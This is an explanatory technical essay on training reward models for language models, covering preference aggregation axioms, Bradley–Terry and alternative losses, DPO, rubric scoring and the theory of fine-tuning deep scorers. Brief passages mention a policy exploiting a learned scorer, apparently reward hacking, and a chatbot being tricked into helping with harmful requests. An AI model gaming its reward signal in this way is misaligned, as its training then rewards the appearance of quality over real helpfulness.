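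Answer X has one more source than answer Y and two fewer caveats. The majority prefers X because they value the extra source more than the two missing caveats, and the minority prefers it because it is shorter. But the scorer adds 0.405 for each source and 0.405 for each caveat, so it scores X 0.405 lower than Y. The comparisons it was fitted to showed that most judges like sources and that most like caveats, but not that those judges care much more about sources. Only comparisons that trade one feature against the other can show that. If the team adds one comparison like X against Y for every 50 of each other kind, X still trails by 0.18. X moves ahead at about one for every 25.

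In the proof by Ge and colleagues, every judge compares every pair, so no kind of comparison is rare. Three items have features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and each has a near-copy. Most judges rank the three in that order, and the rest rank them in reverse. With the logistic loss, the best fit to these three gives the second feature a weight of zero. The near-copy of the last item has slightly less of the first feature and a little more of the second. All the judges prefer it to the original, some because they value the second feature highly and the rest because they dislike the first. But the scorer gives the second feature almost no weight, so it ranks the copy lower. Comparing the two barely changes the weights, because their features are almost the same. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out that the published proof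 has a wrong value for the weights, but that the theorem holds once it is corrected.

Ge and colleagues show that a scorer fitted to majority verdicts reproduces the majority's ranking whenever there is one and a linear scorer can express it. But no linear rule that uses only majority verdicts can always respect unanimity, because a bare majority and a unanimous one produce the same verdict. Ge and colleagues therefore propose a voting procedure that fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the item with the most majority wins among those that a linear scorer can put there without reversing a unanimous preference. The procedure is guaranteed to respect unanimity only if every judge's own ranking is linear in the features, which a team can't verify without asking for complete rankings.

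### Richer scorers and better-spread comparisons

Unanimity can fail even with a more flexible scorer. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows this for scores given by a polynomial of any fixed degree, and for scores from a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width above one and suitably bounded weights. Two features and three judges are enough in both cases. However, the counterexamples use more items as the scorer becomes more flexible. For a fixed set of items, a polynomial of high enough degree can give each item its own score, so the guarantee for free scores applies again. The practical concern is a scorer that must cover far more answers than it can score independently.

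Hollender and Kraiczy explain the failures by a limit on the size of the weights. When judges disagree about a pair, a large score gap in either direction increases the loss, so disagreement restricts how large the weights can grow. Within that limit, frequent comparisons and those between items with very different features have the most influence on how the fit sets the weights.

This suggests changing the data. If the comparisons cover every direction of feature difference uniformly, every difference has the same length, and at least two judges differ, a linear scorer ranks X above Y whenever every judge does. This holds even for pairs that nobody compared. The argument is short for the logistic loss. If the winner leads by g, the loss is −g/2 plus a term that is the same for g and −g. With uniform coverage, that second term depends only on the length of the weight vector. The verdicts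 affect only the first term, which pulls the weights towards the average of the judges' own weights, each scaled to length 1. The fitted weights therefore point in the same direction as that average, which gives X a higher score than Y whenever every judge's weights do.

In the example with sources and caveats, that average is proportional to (0.29, −0.09), so caveats now lower an answer's score and X scores higher than Y.

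A team can equalise the lengths by rescaling the feature differences before computing the loss. This step is necessary because unequal lengths can produce violations even when the directions are uniform. Covering all directions is harder. With hundreds of features, the team may need to reweight the comparisons or collect more, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many would be enough. Their guarantee doesn't cover majority verdicts, which a scorer can still reverse in this setting, though they doubt that this is always a fault. If two camps differ, strict majority rule jumps from one camp's weights to the other's when support passes 50%, and a compromise may be better.

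### Enforcing the verdicts directly

Nasipuri and colleagues take the features and comparisons as given and ask how far a linear scorer must bend. Some rankings are simply out of reach. If three items have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear scorer can produce only two of the six possible rankings. They therefore add an adjustable correction to each item's score:

score = w·x + correction

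A linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently, finds the smallest total correction that makes every unanimous and majority verdict hold by a fixed margin. If majority verdicts form a cycle, the method drops some of them but never a unanimous one.

New items have no correction, so a deployed scorer can use only w·x. Another version of the program therefore adds a penalty whenever w·x alone misses the margin. The team tested it on data from the Habermas Machine project, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. Each trial combined 500 questions and represented each statement as 768 numbers. The table shows the share of verdicts that each linear scorer reversed.

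| Verdicts | Linear Bradley–Terry | Linear program with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Other majority | 22.71% | 1.72% |
| All | 17.51% | 1.39% |

The Bradley–Terry scorer reversed about one unanimous verdict in 45, so the problem occurs outside constructed examples. But the table counts errors only on the verdicts used for fitting. With 768 weights and at most 3,000 verdicts, a method designed to reproduce majority verdicts should do well on them, and these numbers don't show how it would rank new statements. The guarantee of no violations covers only the corrected scores. The method also treats a three-to-two majority much like a four-to-one majority, which discards information that Bradley–Terry uses.

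### What it costs to keep the disagreement

All these methods still produce one score for everyone. A team that wants to preserve the disagreement first needs data that reveal it, and pooled comparisons often don't. Suppose half the judges rank A over B over C and half rank C over B over A. The votes on each pair split evenly, as they would if all the judges were indifferent and tossed coins.

Two comparisons from each judge are enough to tell the divided group from the coin-tossers. In the divided group, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, while among the coin-tossers only half do. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per judge are enough to identify the types of judge in a population. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a less favourable result, in which judges must rank three or more answers. Either way, the team needs several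 judgements from each person and must record who made them.

Predicting a distribution of scores for each item requires the least extra data. Siththaranjan and colleagues fit such distributions to ordinary pooled comparisons, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* shows that Bradley–Terry is a special case of this approach. On the mixed helpful and harmless data, the distributions showed where the two aims conflicted, even though the scorer was not told which set of instructions each comparison came from. Ranking answers cautiously, by penalising a wide spread, made the scorer much less likely to prefer answers in which a chatbot had been tricked into helping with a harmful request. But a wide distribution may mean that judges disagree or that each judge is unsure. The builder must also choose how cautious to be, since ranking by the average ignores a minority's strong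 objections and ranking by a low percentile can let that minority come close to vetoing an answer.

Some models give each judge a reliability parameter instead. In a version that *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes, judge u prefers item i to item j with probability

σ(γᵤ(sᵢ − sⱼ))

A judge whose verdicts fit the shared scores poorly gets a small γᵤ and less influence. This is useful when some judges are careless, but it is a poor choice when judges have different values, because the verdicts of a consistent minority also fit the shared scores poorly and the model treats them as noise.

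A separate scorer for each group avoids this, but each scorer has less data. For a group that supplies a tenth of the comparisons, the error bound for linear scorers is about three times as large as the pooled one. Pulling each group's weights towards the shared weights reduces the problem, but it also makes the scorers for minority groups more like everyone else's. A scorer for each individual has even less data, and on the PRISM data individual scorers ordered pairs no better than shared weights did. The builder also has to decide which groups get a scorer, and which scorer to use for someone whose group is unknown.

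If one answer must serve several groups, the team can combine their scores by an explicit rule, which people can then debate. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but multiplying the values favours the first answer, as does considering only the worst-off group. However, comparisons alone don't put the groups on a common scale. A group that chooses more erratically gets smaller scores, so a plain average gives it less influence. A common scale requires ratings or some other measure of how strongly people feel, and response times may help.

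The most radical option is to give up scores and model the chance that one item beats another. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* trains a policy to maximise its win rate against the strongest rival policy. For the 70% cycle, that policy chooses A, B and C a third of the time each and wins half its comparisons against any opponent. In the example with 60% and 40%, it always chooses A, so the minority gets its last choice every time. The value choice here is majority rule, with chance deciding only where majority preferences form a cycle.

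Halpern and colleagues report a theoretical advantage for Nash learning. They assume that each judge follows Bradley–Terry, with utilities between 0 and 1 and a parameter η that sets how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. When η is large, choosing the Borda winner gives, in the worst case, an average utility lower than the best possible by a factor of about η or more. No rule that uses one comparison per judge can guarantee a factor below about η/2, and Nash learning achieves that limit.

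A model that predicts the preference for each pair directly needs more data and computation than one that scores each item separately. Fifty items have 49 independent score gaps but 1,225 pairwise probabilities, so the pairwise model must use similar pairs to estimate the probabilities for pairs that nobody compared. Choosing among 64 answers takes 64 evaluations with a scorer, while comparing every pair takes 2,016.

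## Building and training a deep scorer

A linear scorer can use only the features it is given. The twelve features computed for the PRISM answers captured length and formatting, so GPT-4's answer would have scored about the same if it had named the wrong president. Nobody can write a formula for whether an answer is correct, clear or tactful, so developers let a neural network learn the features. A deep scorer still ends in a linear unit, but its inputs come from a network with up to billions of weights, which gradient descent also adjusts.

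### From backgammon to chatbots

In 1988, Gerald Tesauro trained a network on comparisons so that it would choose backgammon moves as an expert would. An expert's recorded move shows only that the expert thought it better than the other legal moves. Tesauro therefore trained the network on pairs of positions, one reached by the expert's move and one by a rejected move, to pick the expert's. When both positions pass through the same weights, each gets its own score, so the network's preferences cannot form a cycle. Neurogammon, the program he built with this method, won the backgammon tournament at the first Computer Olympiad in 1989.

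In 2005, Chris Burges and colleagues at Microsoft published RankNet, which learned to rank web-search results by applying the logistic loss to the difference between two network scores. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used the same loss to train a policy. People compared video clips a second or two long, and about 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts in 2020 and to general instructions with InstructGPT in 2022. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of much larger models that had only been prompted (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

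The loss hardly changed between RankNet and InstructGPT, but the initial weights did. RankNet started with random weights and learned everything from relevance labels. OpenAI's later scorers started as language models that had already learned a lot about text by predicting it.

### Turning a language model into a scorer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes a long list of numbers called the hidden state. The final layer multiplies the hidden state by a large matrix to predict the next token. To build a scorer, developers remove this matrix and put one linear unit, the head, in its place:

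score = w·h + b

Here h is the hidden state at the last token of the answer. *CRISP* (2026), which trains reward models to judge cultural propriety, uses this formula and starts the head from random values. The constant b cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so training on comparisons never changes it.

The score comes from the last token because each hidden state in such a model depends only on the text up to that point, so only the last one depends on the whole answer. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that the standard recipe discards the outputs at all earlier tokens. Programs pad short answers to give every answer in a batch the same length, so Lambert's sample code finds the last real token before reading the score.

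If only the head could change, this would be the logistic regression on feature differences described earlier, with h as the features, and its guarantees would hold. Training the rest of the network requires the slope of the loss for every weight. Backpropagation computes these slopes by working backwards from the loss, one layer at a time, using the chain rule of calculus. The whole procedure is short:

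```
for each batch of prompts:
    for each answer in the batch:
        h = network(prompt + answer), at the last real token
        score = w·h + b
    loss = average over pairs of ln(1 + exp(loser's score − winner's score))
    backpropagate to get the slope of the loss for every weight
    move every weight a small step against its slope
```

Suppose the hidden state has only three entries. The winner's is (2, 1, 0), the loser's is (1, 1, 1), and the head's weights are (0.1, 0.3, 0.2). The winner scores 0.5 and the loser 0.6, so the scorer gives the actual winner a probability of 0.475 and the push is 0.525. The feature difference is (1, 0, −1). With a step size of 0.1, the head's weights become

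(0.1, 0.3, 0.2) + 0.1 × 0.525 × (1, 0, −1) = (0.1525, 0.3, 0.1475)

The winner now scores 0.605 and the loser 0.600, so this one step has corrected the order.

The second weight did not move, because both answers have the same value for the second feature. A linear scorer would learn nothing about that feature from this pair. In a deep scorer, backpropagation also computes the slope of the loss for each feature. The loss falls if the winner's features move in the direction of the head's weights, (0.1, 0.3, 0.2), and the loser's move in the opposite direction. The slope is steepest for the second feature, so the layers below may change until the two answers differ on it. But training can't change one answer's features freely, because the same weights process every text.

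### A documented recipe

Developers seldom publish all the settings of their reward models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA report on training reasoning models, lists most of the settings for its reward model. The team started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a chat model with 72 billion weights, and trained it on 82,000 comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss.

About 46,000 of the comparisons came from the public HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets, after the team removed pairs that judges had called similar. They generated more pairs in which a weaker language model wrote the good answer and a stronger one wrote the bad answer. This prevents the scorer from picking the good answer just by recognising the stronger model's style. To get a bad answer from the stronger model, they gave it a slightly altered prompt, so it wrote a fluent answer to the wrong question. Asking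 strong models directly for subtly wrong answers did not work.

The table compares their settings with two recipes from 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-weight reward model in place of human judges so they could produce up to 300,000 comparisons.

| Recipe | Size of starting model | Comparisons per step | Step size | Passes over the data |
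|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 72 billion weights | 256 | 0.000002 | 1 |
| Aouad and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | 600 | 0.00001 | 1 |
| *CRISP* | 0.6 billion | 32 | 0.00002 | 2 |
| *CRISP* | 4 billion | 32 | 0.00001 | 2 |

All three teams used AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step.

### Why the settings look like this

The step sizes are far smaller than in the linear examples. Adam moves each weight by roughly the step size or less, however steep the slope is. Wang and colleagues made about 320 updates, so a typical weight could move by about 0.0006 in total, whereas weights in such networks are on the order of 0.01. The score can still change a lot because billions of small movements add up. This is one reason larger networks usually need smaller step sizes. Large steps could also damage the features the language model learned from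 text, especially at the start, when the slopes passed back through the random head have little to do with quality.

According to Lambert, most teams make only one pass through the comparisons because a large network can start to memorise them. Wang and colleagues tried longer training and found that one pass gave the best results. *CRISP*, however, uses two passes.

InstructGPT's judges ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Nine answers give 36 comparisons, and each answer appears in eight of them. If a team shuffles these comparisons into separate batches, one pass over the data updates the network on the same answer up to eight times, much like making several passes. OpenAI therefore put all the comparisons from one prompt into the same batch. This also saves computation, since the network can process each answer once instead of once for each comparison it appears in. OpenAI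 averaged the loss within each prompt because otherwise a prompt with nine answers would count six times as much as a prompt with four.

Aouad and colleagues avoided repeating answers by dividing the 600 answers to each prompt into 300 separate pairs. Each update used all the pairs from two prompts.

The Bradley–Terry loss leaves the zero point of the scores arbitrary, and the effect is visible in real reward models. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on an openly documented language model, used the same reward model to score answers from several public datasets. The answers that judges rejected in Arena Human Preference averaged 12.08, while the answers that judges chose in HH-RLHF averaged −4.23. This doesn't show that the rejected answers in the first dataset are better than the chosen answers in the second.

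Centring subtracts a constant from every score. OpenAI chose the constant so that answers written by its labellers averaged zero, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests subtracting a running mean. A single constant makes the scores easier to handle but cannot remove an offset that differs from prompt to prompt. Some training methods don't need centring. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, compares each answer's score with the average for other answers to the same prompt, so any constant cancels.

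The zero point of the scores still matters if another rule depends on it. In *Rufus-Air*, a penalty lowers the score of an overlong answer only when that score is positive. Adding 5 to every score would leave the reward model's predictions unchanged, but the penalty would then apply to more long answers.

### Choosing the loss

Gradient descent can train a deep scorer with any differentiable loss. Ricardo Rei and colleagues used squared error for COMET (2020), which scores machine translations. COMET takes the original sentence, the translation and a human reference translation, and predicts the rating a person would give. The HelpSteer2 team also fitted ratings with squared error, but gave the network five outputs, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

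Squared error carries over every judge's private use of the rating scale, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss ignores how much better the winner was. Meta's Llama 2 team tried to restore this information by subtracting a margin m from the gap:

loss = −ln σ(s_winner − s_loser − m)

If judges rated the winner 5 and the loser 2, the margin could be 3. The scorer then has to put the winner more than 3 points ahead before the push falls below a half. The fitted gap no longer translates directly into a win probability. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its improvements diminished after scaling.

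Plain classification treats each answer separately, with the label "won" or "lost":

loss = −ln σ(s_winner) − ln(1 − σ(s_loser))

The score then estimates the log-odds that an answer beats a typical rival. Training does not require pairing answers, so a team can use standard classifiers, including decision trees.

The table compares these losses on one pair. The winner currently scores 1 and the loser 0, their ratings are 5 and 2, and the judge called the winner "much better". Each entry is the push on the score, which is the negative slope of the loss (for squared error, of half the square).

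| Loss | Push on winner's score | Push on loser's score |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on ratings | +4 | +2 |
| Bradley–Terry | +0.27 | −0.27 |
| Bradley–Terry with a margin of 3 | +0.88 | −0.88 |
| Bradley–Terry with triple weight | +0.81 | −0.81 |
| Classification | +0.27 | −0.50 |

Squared error also raises the loser's score, because the judge gave it a 2 and the scorer gave it a 0. Margins and weights have similar effects here, but they differ once the gap is large. At a gap of 3, the push is still 0.5 with the margin but 0.14 with the triple-weighted loss.

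*HelpSteer2-Preference* provides a fair test of ratings against comparisons, because its judges supplied both for the same answers. With matched data, neither squared error on the ratings nor the Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons was clearly better. The best scorer was a network trained first on helpfulness ratings and then on comparisons, each weighted by the strength of the preference. The ratings may be a useful starting point, but training on both also gives the network more data in total, so the gain may not come from combining the two losses.

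### Is the right order enough?

*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) argues that a scorer needs to rank answers correctly but need not predict how often judges will prefer one to another. If so, training with the Bradley–Terry loss solves a harder problem than necessary, and classification may work just as well.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* reports more than 12,000 runs testing this. Six language models wrote answers to prompts from two datasets. The researchers used an existing reward model in place of human judges and added errors to its judgements, more often when two answers had similar scores. They then fitted small networks and decision trees to fixed numerical summaries of the answers. Each fitted scorer picked the best of 500 new answers, and the researchers checked its choice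 with the original reward model.

Classification usually gave the larger improvement and lost less as labels became noisier. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Human labels are often noisier than that, which favours classification, but human errors may follow patterns that the simulation left out. The results may not carry over to recipes that train the whole language model, because the scorers worked on fixed summaries.

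Only the order of the scores matters when picking the best of 500 answers, but Razin and colleagues proved that in reinforcement learning the size of the gaps between scores matters too.

The same experiments tested comparisons between answers to different prompts. These usually produced better scorers, especially when answers to one prompt were all of similar quality. This is because answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so judges make fewer mistakes about which is better. In a calculation that assumes normally distributed quality, judges label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If average quality varies between prompts as much as quality varies within a prompt, they label 72.5% of cross-prompt pairs correctly. But the simulated judge already had a score for every answer. People find it hard to compare answers to different tasks, and the simulation did not estimate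 how many errors this would cause.

### Scorers that reason before judging

A standard scorer processes the answer once and outputs a number. A generative reward model first writes out its reasoning about the answer, so it can, for example, work through a calculation before judging. It is harder to train because the human judges supplied only their final preferences, not labels for the reasoning.

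One approach shows the model both answers, lets it reason and name a winner, and uses reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for agreeing with the judge and 0 otherwise. Another has the model reason about each answer separately and score it, and gives the reward if the judge's choice scores higher. Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, found that such training was often unstable and that the resulting models frequently did worse than an ordinary Bradley–Terry scorer. They argue that this training gives every pair the same weight, including pairs the model already judges correctly.

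In their own method, the model reasons about one answer and then faces the question of whether the answer is good. Let p be the probability that it says "Yes", averaged over all the reasoning it might write. The predicted preference is

P(winner preferred) = p_winner / (p_winner + p_loser)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with ln p as the score. The push is again one minus the predicted probability of the judge's choice, so pairs the model gets wrong count for more.

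Suppose the model writes two pieces of reasoning about each answer. The winner's pieces lead to "Yes" with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and the loser's with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. The averages are 0.6 and 0.4, so the predicted preference for the winner is 60% and the push is 0.4. Training then makes "Yes" more likely for the winner, along with the reasoning that led to it. The piece that led to 0.9 gets 0.9/1.2, or three quarters, of the winner's share of the update. For the loser, training makes "Yes" and the reasoning that led to it less likely.

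Feng and colleagues report that this method consistently beat the earlier ones on helpfulness and harmlessness, instruction following, and mathematics. But it rewards reasoning that leads to the judge's verdict, even if the reasoning is unsound. It also takes far more computation than an ordinary scorer, because the model has to write text for every answer it scores.

### Direct preference optimisation

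If the aim is only to train a policy, the separate scorer can be left out. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues showed how in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), usually shortened to DPO. Their derivation starts from ordinary training with a scorer, in which a policy π tries to get a high score s without moving far from its starting point π₀. KL divergence measures the distance, and β sets how heavily it counts:

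average score − β × KL divergence of π from π₀

Aouad and colleagues give the policy that maximises this quantity, here written with β as the weight of the penalty:

π(answer) = π₀(answer) × e^(s/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities for one prompt add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

s = β ln(π(answer) / π₀(answer)) + β ln Z

Any policy can therefore be read as the best response to some scorer. Z is too hard to compute, since it sums over every possible answer, but it is the same for two answers to one prompt and cancels in the score gap. DPO puts this gap into the Bradley–Terry loss:

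g = β [ln(π(winner)/π₀(winner)) − ln(π(loser)/π₀(loser))]

loss = ln(1 + e^(−g))

Gradient descent now adjusts the policy itself. Suppose β is 0.1 and, since training began, the winner's log-probability has risen from −50 to −48 and the loser's has fallen from −60 to −63. The gap is then 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, which means a 62% chance that the judge prefers the winner.

The loss would be the same if the winner had fallen from −50 to −52 and the loser from −60 to −67. DPO can therefore lower its loss while making the preferred answer less likely. The lost probability may shift to answers that nobody compared.

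The penalty on distance also protects less against overfitting than the derivation suggests. If every pair is compared once and the policy can fit all the verdicts, the loss keeps falling as the gaps grow, just as it did when one item won ten comparisons out of ten. A larger β reduces the change in the policy needed for each gap, but it doesn't set a finite limit. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* cites earlier work on this kind of overfitting.

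DPO is simpler than training a scorer and then running reinforcement learning. It also needs no new answers during training, though this is its main weakness too. The *Rufus-Air* team chose a separate reward model because it could score the policy's current answers, whereas DPO would have learned from a fixed set.

### Where learned scorers are still used

For tasks with checkable answers, developers have largely replaced learned scorers with programs that compare a mathematical result with the known one or run code against tests. Wang and colleagues trained with their learned scorer first, to improve helpfulness and general quality, and then with such checks for instruction following, mathematics and programming. They did not use the learned scorer on maths prompts because doing so had lowered performance on a competition mathematics test by 2%.

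*Rufus-Air* uses the opposite order and puts its learned scorer in the last stage. Its team reasoned that a policy can exploit a learned scorer more easily than a reliable check, and that using the scorer late gives the policy less time to do so. The scorer helped make final answers concise, helpful and harmless. It could not reliably judge whether an answer met complicated instructions, so the team left out prompts that had them.

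A programmed check and a learned scorer can also work together. A program can confirm that a summary has fewer than 300 words, but not that it is good. For one group of models, Wang and colleagues gave an answer no reward if it broke the stated constraints, however good its style. If it met them, its reward was 1 plus a number between 0 and 1 that rose with its learned score relative to other answers to the same prompt.

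Learned scorers are also still used for tasks whose answers can be checked. *CodeScaler* (2026) trains a Bradley–Terry scorer on pairs of programs and uses it to train policies and to choose among finished answers.

Written rubrics cover some of the tasks that no program can check. A language model decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met, as in *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026):

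score = Σ wₖaₖ / Σ wₖ

Here aₖ is 1 if the answer meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't. Developers can see why an answer scored badly, which a single learned number doesn't show. But five equally weighted criteria allow only six different scores, so many answers tie. *Open Rubric System* (2026) criticises scoring answers one at a time for this difficulty in telling them apart, and compares them in pairs instead.

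*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining checkable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open questions did better than using either alone.

A model must still apply the rubric, and developers may train that model too. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several leading language models judge each answer against the rubric, and the scorer learns to match the median of their verdicts. People may write or approve the criteria, but the scorer's training data no longer come from human judges. The scorer therefore learns errors that most of the language models share, just as it would learn shared human biases if people supplied the ratings.

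## Which guarantees survive in a deep scorer

For a linear scorer, theorists can prove where gradient descent ends up, which step sizes are safe and how the error shrinks with more data. Most of these proofs assume the score is linear in the weights, which isn't true of a deep scorer. Some of the guarantees therefore fail, others hold only under conditions that real reward models don't meet, and a few carry over in full because they never depended on the weights.

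### What carries over

The squared error and the logistic loss are still convex in the scores. If gradient descent could adjust each item's score directly, it would move toward the lowest loss, as it does in a Bradley–Terry fit with a free score for every item.

With squared error, the best-fitting deep scorer is still the closest approximation to the average rating that the network can express. This approximation is usually closer than a linear scorer's, so a deep scorer can also reproduce the judges' shared biases more faithfully.

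Hoeffding's inequality holds regardless of how the scorer works, so a held-out test is as reliable for a scorer with a billion weights as for one with twelve.

The head of a deep scorer is a linear unit, so wherever the slope of the loss is zero, the head's weights are the best possible for the features the network computes at that point. If the scorer is still poor, the problem is in the features.

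### Two weights multiplied together

The smallest scorer with two layers multiplies a single feature x by one weight and then by another:

score = u·v·x

Suppose the data contain one item with x = 1 and a rating of 3. The loss is ½(3 − uv)², and each gradient step is

u ← u + η(3 − uv)v

v ← v + η(3 − uv)u

Each weight's step now includes the other weight as a factor. If both weights are zero, neither moves, although the loss there is 4.5 and the lowest possible loss is 0. This could not happen with a convex loss, whose gradient is zero only at a minimum. Training on comparisons has the same flat point, because 1 − p is also multiplied by the other weight.

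Gradient descent rarely stops permanently at such a point. In this example it does so only if it starts there or if the two weights start exactly opposite, such as 0.5 and −0.5. But it can spend many steps nearby. With both weights starting at 0.01 and a step size of 0.1, the score is only 0.02 after ten steps, then reaches 2.97 by step 25.

Any two weights whose product is 3 fit the rating exactly, so the best solutions form a curve. The weights (1, 3) and (3, 1) both have zero loss, but the point halfway between them, (2, 2), gives a score of 4 and a loss of 0.5. If the loss were convex, the halfway point would have zero loss too.

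The safe step size varies along this curve. The limit is 2 divided by the largest curvature, which at a solution is u² + v². This gives a limit of 0.33 where both weights equal √3, and 0.002 at (30, 0.1). A team can compute the limit from the items before training a linear scorer with squared error, but a deep scorer's limit depends on its current weights, so teams find a workable step size by trial.

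Every point on the curve gives the same score to any new item. With more features that is no longer true. Take the scorer

score = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂

and one item that has both features equal to 1 and a rating of 2. If u₁ and v₁ start at 0.1 and u₂ and v₂ at 0.01, every gradient step multiplies all four weights by the same factor. The first product starts out 100 times as large as the second and stays so, and the two end at 1.98 and 0.02. A linear scorer with the same starting products, 0.01 and 0.0001, would add equal amounts to both and end at about 1.00 and 1.00. Both scorers fit the rating perfectly, but a new item with only the first feature scores 1.98 on one and 1.00 on the other.

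The rule that gradient descent from near zero finds the smallest-norm solution fails when the model has one extra layer. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites results in which the size of the starting weights, and their relative size across layers, determine which solution a network reaches. A reward model gets almost all of its starting weights from a language model.

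### Very wide networks

A network can have a non-convex loss and still train almost like a linear scorer, provided that its weights hardly move. Near the starting weights θ₀,

score(θ) ≈ score(θ₀) + (slopes of the score at θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

The right side is a linear scorer in the changes θ − θ₀. Its feature for each weight in the network is the slope of the item's score with respect to that weight at the start. For u·v·x, the two features are v₀x and u₀x, and the approximation leaves out only the term (u − u₀)(v − v₀)x.

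The wider a network is, the less each weight has to move to change the score by a given amount. For example, a network might sum m terms of the form u·v·x, each with its own weights u and v, and divide the total by √m. If every weight starts at 1 or −1, with half the products u·v equal to +1 and half equal to −1, the score starts at 0. To raise the score to 3 for an item with x = 1, gradient descent with small steps changes each weight by about 15% when m = 100 and about 1.5% when m = 10,000. The features change by the same percentages, so they stay almost fixed in the wider network.

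Theorists describe such training with a kernel, which measures how a step on one item affects another:

K(A, B) = (slopes of A's score)·(slopes of B's score)

A small gradient step on item A changes B's score by roughly the step size times A's error times the kernel K(A, B). For a linear scorer, K is the dot product of the two items' features, x_A·x_B, and never changes. In 2018 Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed that a network's kernel also stops changing as its layers become infinitely wide, and named it the neural tangent kernel. Jaehoon Lee and colleagues worked out the resulting linear training in 2019. *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) recounts that several groups, including Simon Du and colleagues, also proved in 2019 that sufficiently wide networks reach zero training loss while their weights move very little. Gradient descent then stays in a region where the loss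 behaves as if it were convex.

*Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists the strict conditions: random starting weights, hidden layers of infinite width, special scaling factors, an infinitesimal step size and unlimited training time. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) adds that the proof covering all of training is for the squared loss. The logistic loss is a problem because training on separable comparisons keeps widening the score gaps forever, and a network of any fixed width can do that only by moving its weights ever further from their starting values.

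The larger drawback is that the features stay fixed, although the reason for using a deep scorer was to learn them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that predictions from linearised networks often overestimate how much data a real network needs. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), practical networks are often far from the wide limit, and their kernels shift towards the task during training.

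### How well this describes fine-tuned language models

Reward models have finite width and start from pretrained weights, but fine-tuning changes those weights only slightly. For pretrained models, the evidence that small weight changes make training linear is experimental and mixed.

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) tested 14 language tasks with a handful of examples each. When a meaningful prompt let the model answer by predicting a word, fine-tuning often matched the kernel's predictions, but on some tasks it did not. This result may not apply to reward models, which replace the word-predicting layer with a randomly initialized head.

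Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model with 125 million weights, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the full network. They added a penalty λ that pulls the weights back towards their starting values. The table gives their results for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The third column is the KL divergence between the predictions of the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation.

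| Penalty λ | Distance moved by the weights | Divergence from the linear version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 0.54 | 91.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 93.0% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 89.3% |

A divergence of 0.5 is large if the unit is the natural logarithm, about that of a 95% forecast from a coin toss. On a second task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, the linear version was closer, with a divergence of 0.21 without the penalty and 0.11 with the strongest one. However, the strongest penalty also lowered accuracy from 79.7% to 74.6%. Despite the paper's title, its numbers support only a rough approximation. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues say that a penalty can make training linear, not that fine-tuning is always linear. Their bound on the difference also grows with training time.

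Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, studied policies trained with automatically checked rewards. A linear approximation often described these policies well, and their internal features barely changed. In a smaller experiment with images, they made some classes much rarer than others in the pretraining data. The more uneven the data, the longer later training took to learn the rare classes. When a network stays close to its starting features, how quickly it learns a task depends on how well those features suit it.

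Neither of these 2026 studies trained a reward model. No theorem in this line of work guarantees that fine-tuning a language model on comparisons reaches the lowest loss. In practice, teams worry more that large networks fit their training comparisons too well.

### How much data a deep scorer needs

For a linear scorer, quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound on the error in the score gaps. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound for deep scorers that shrinks far more slowly as comparisons are added.

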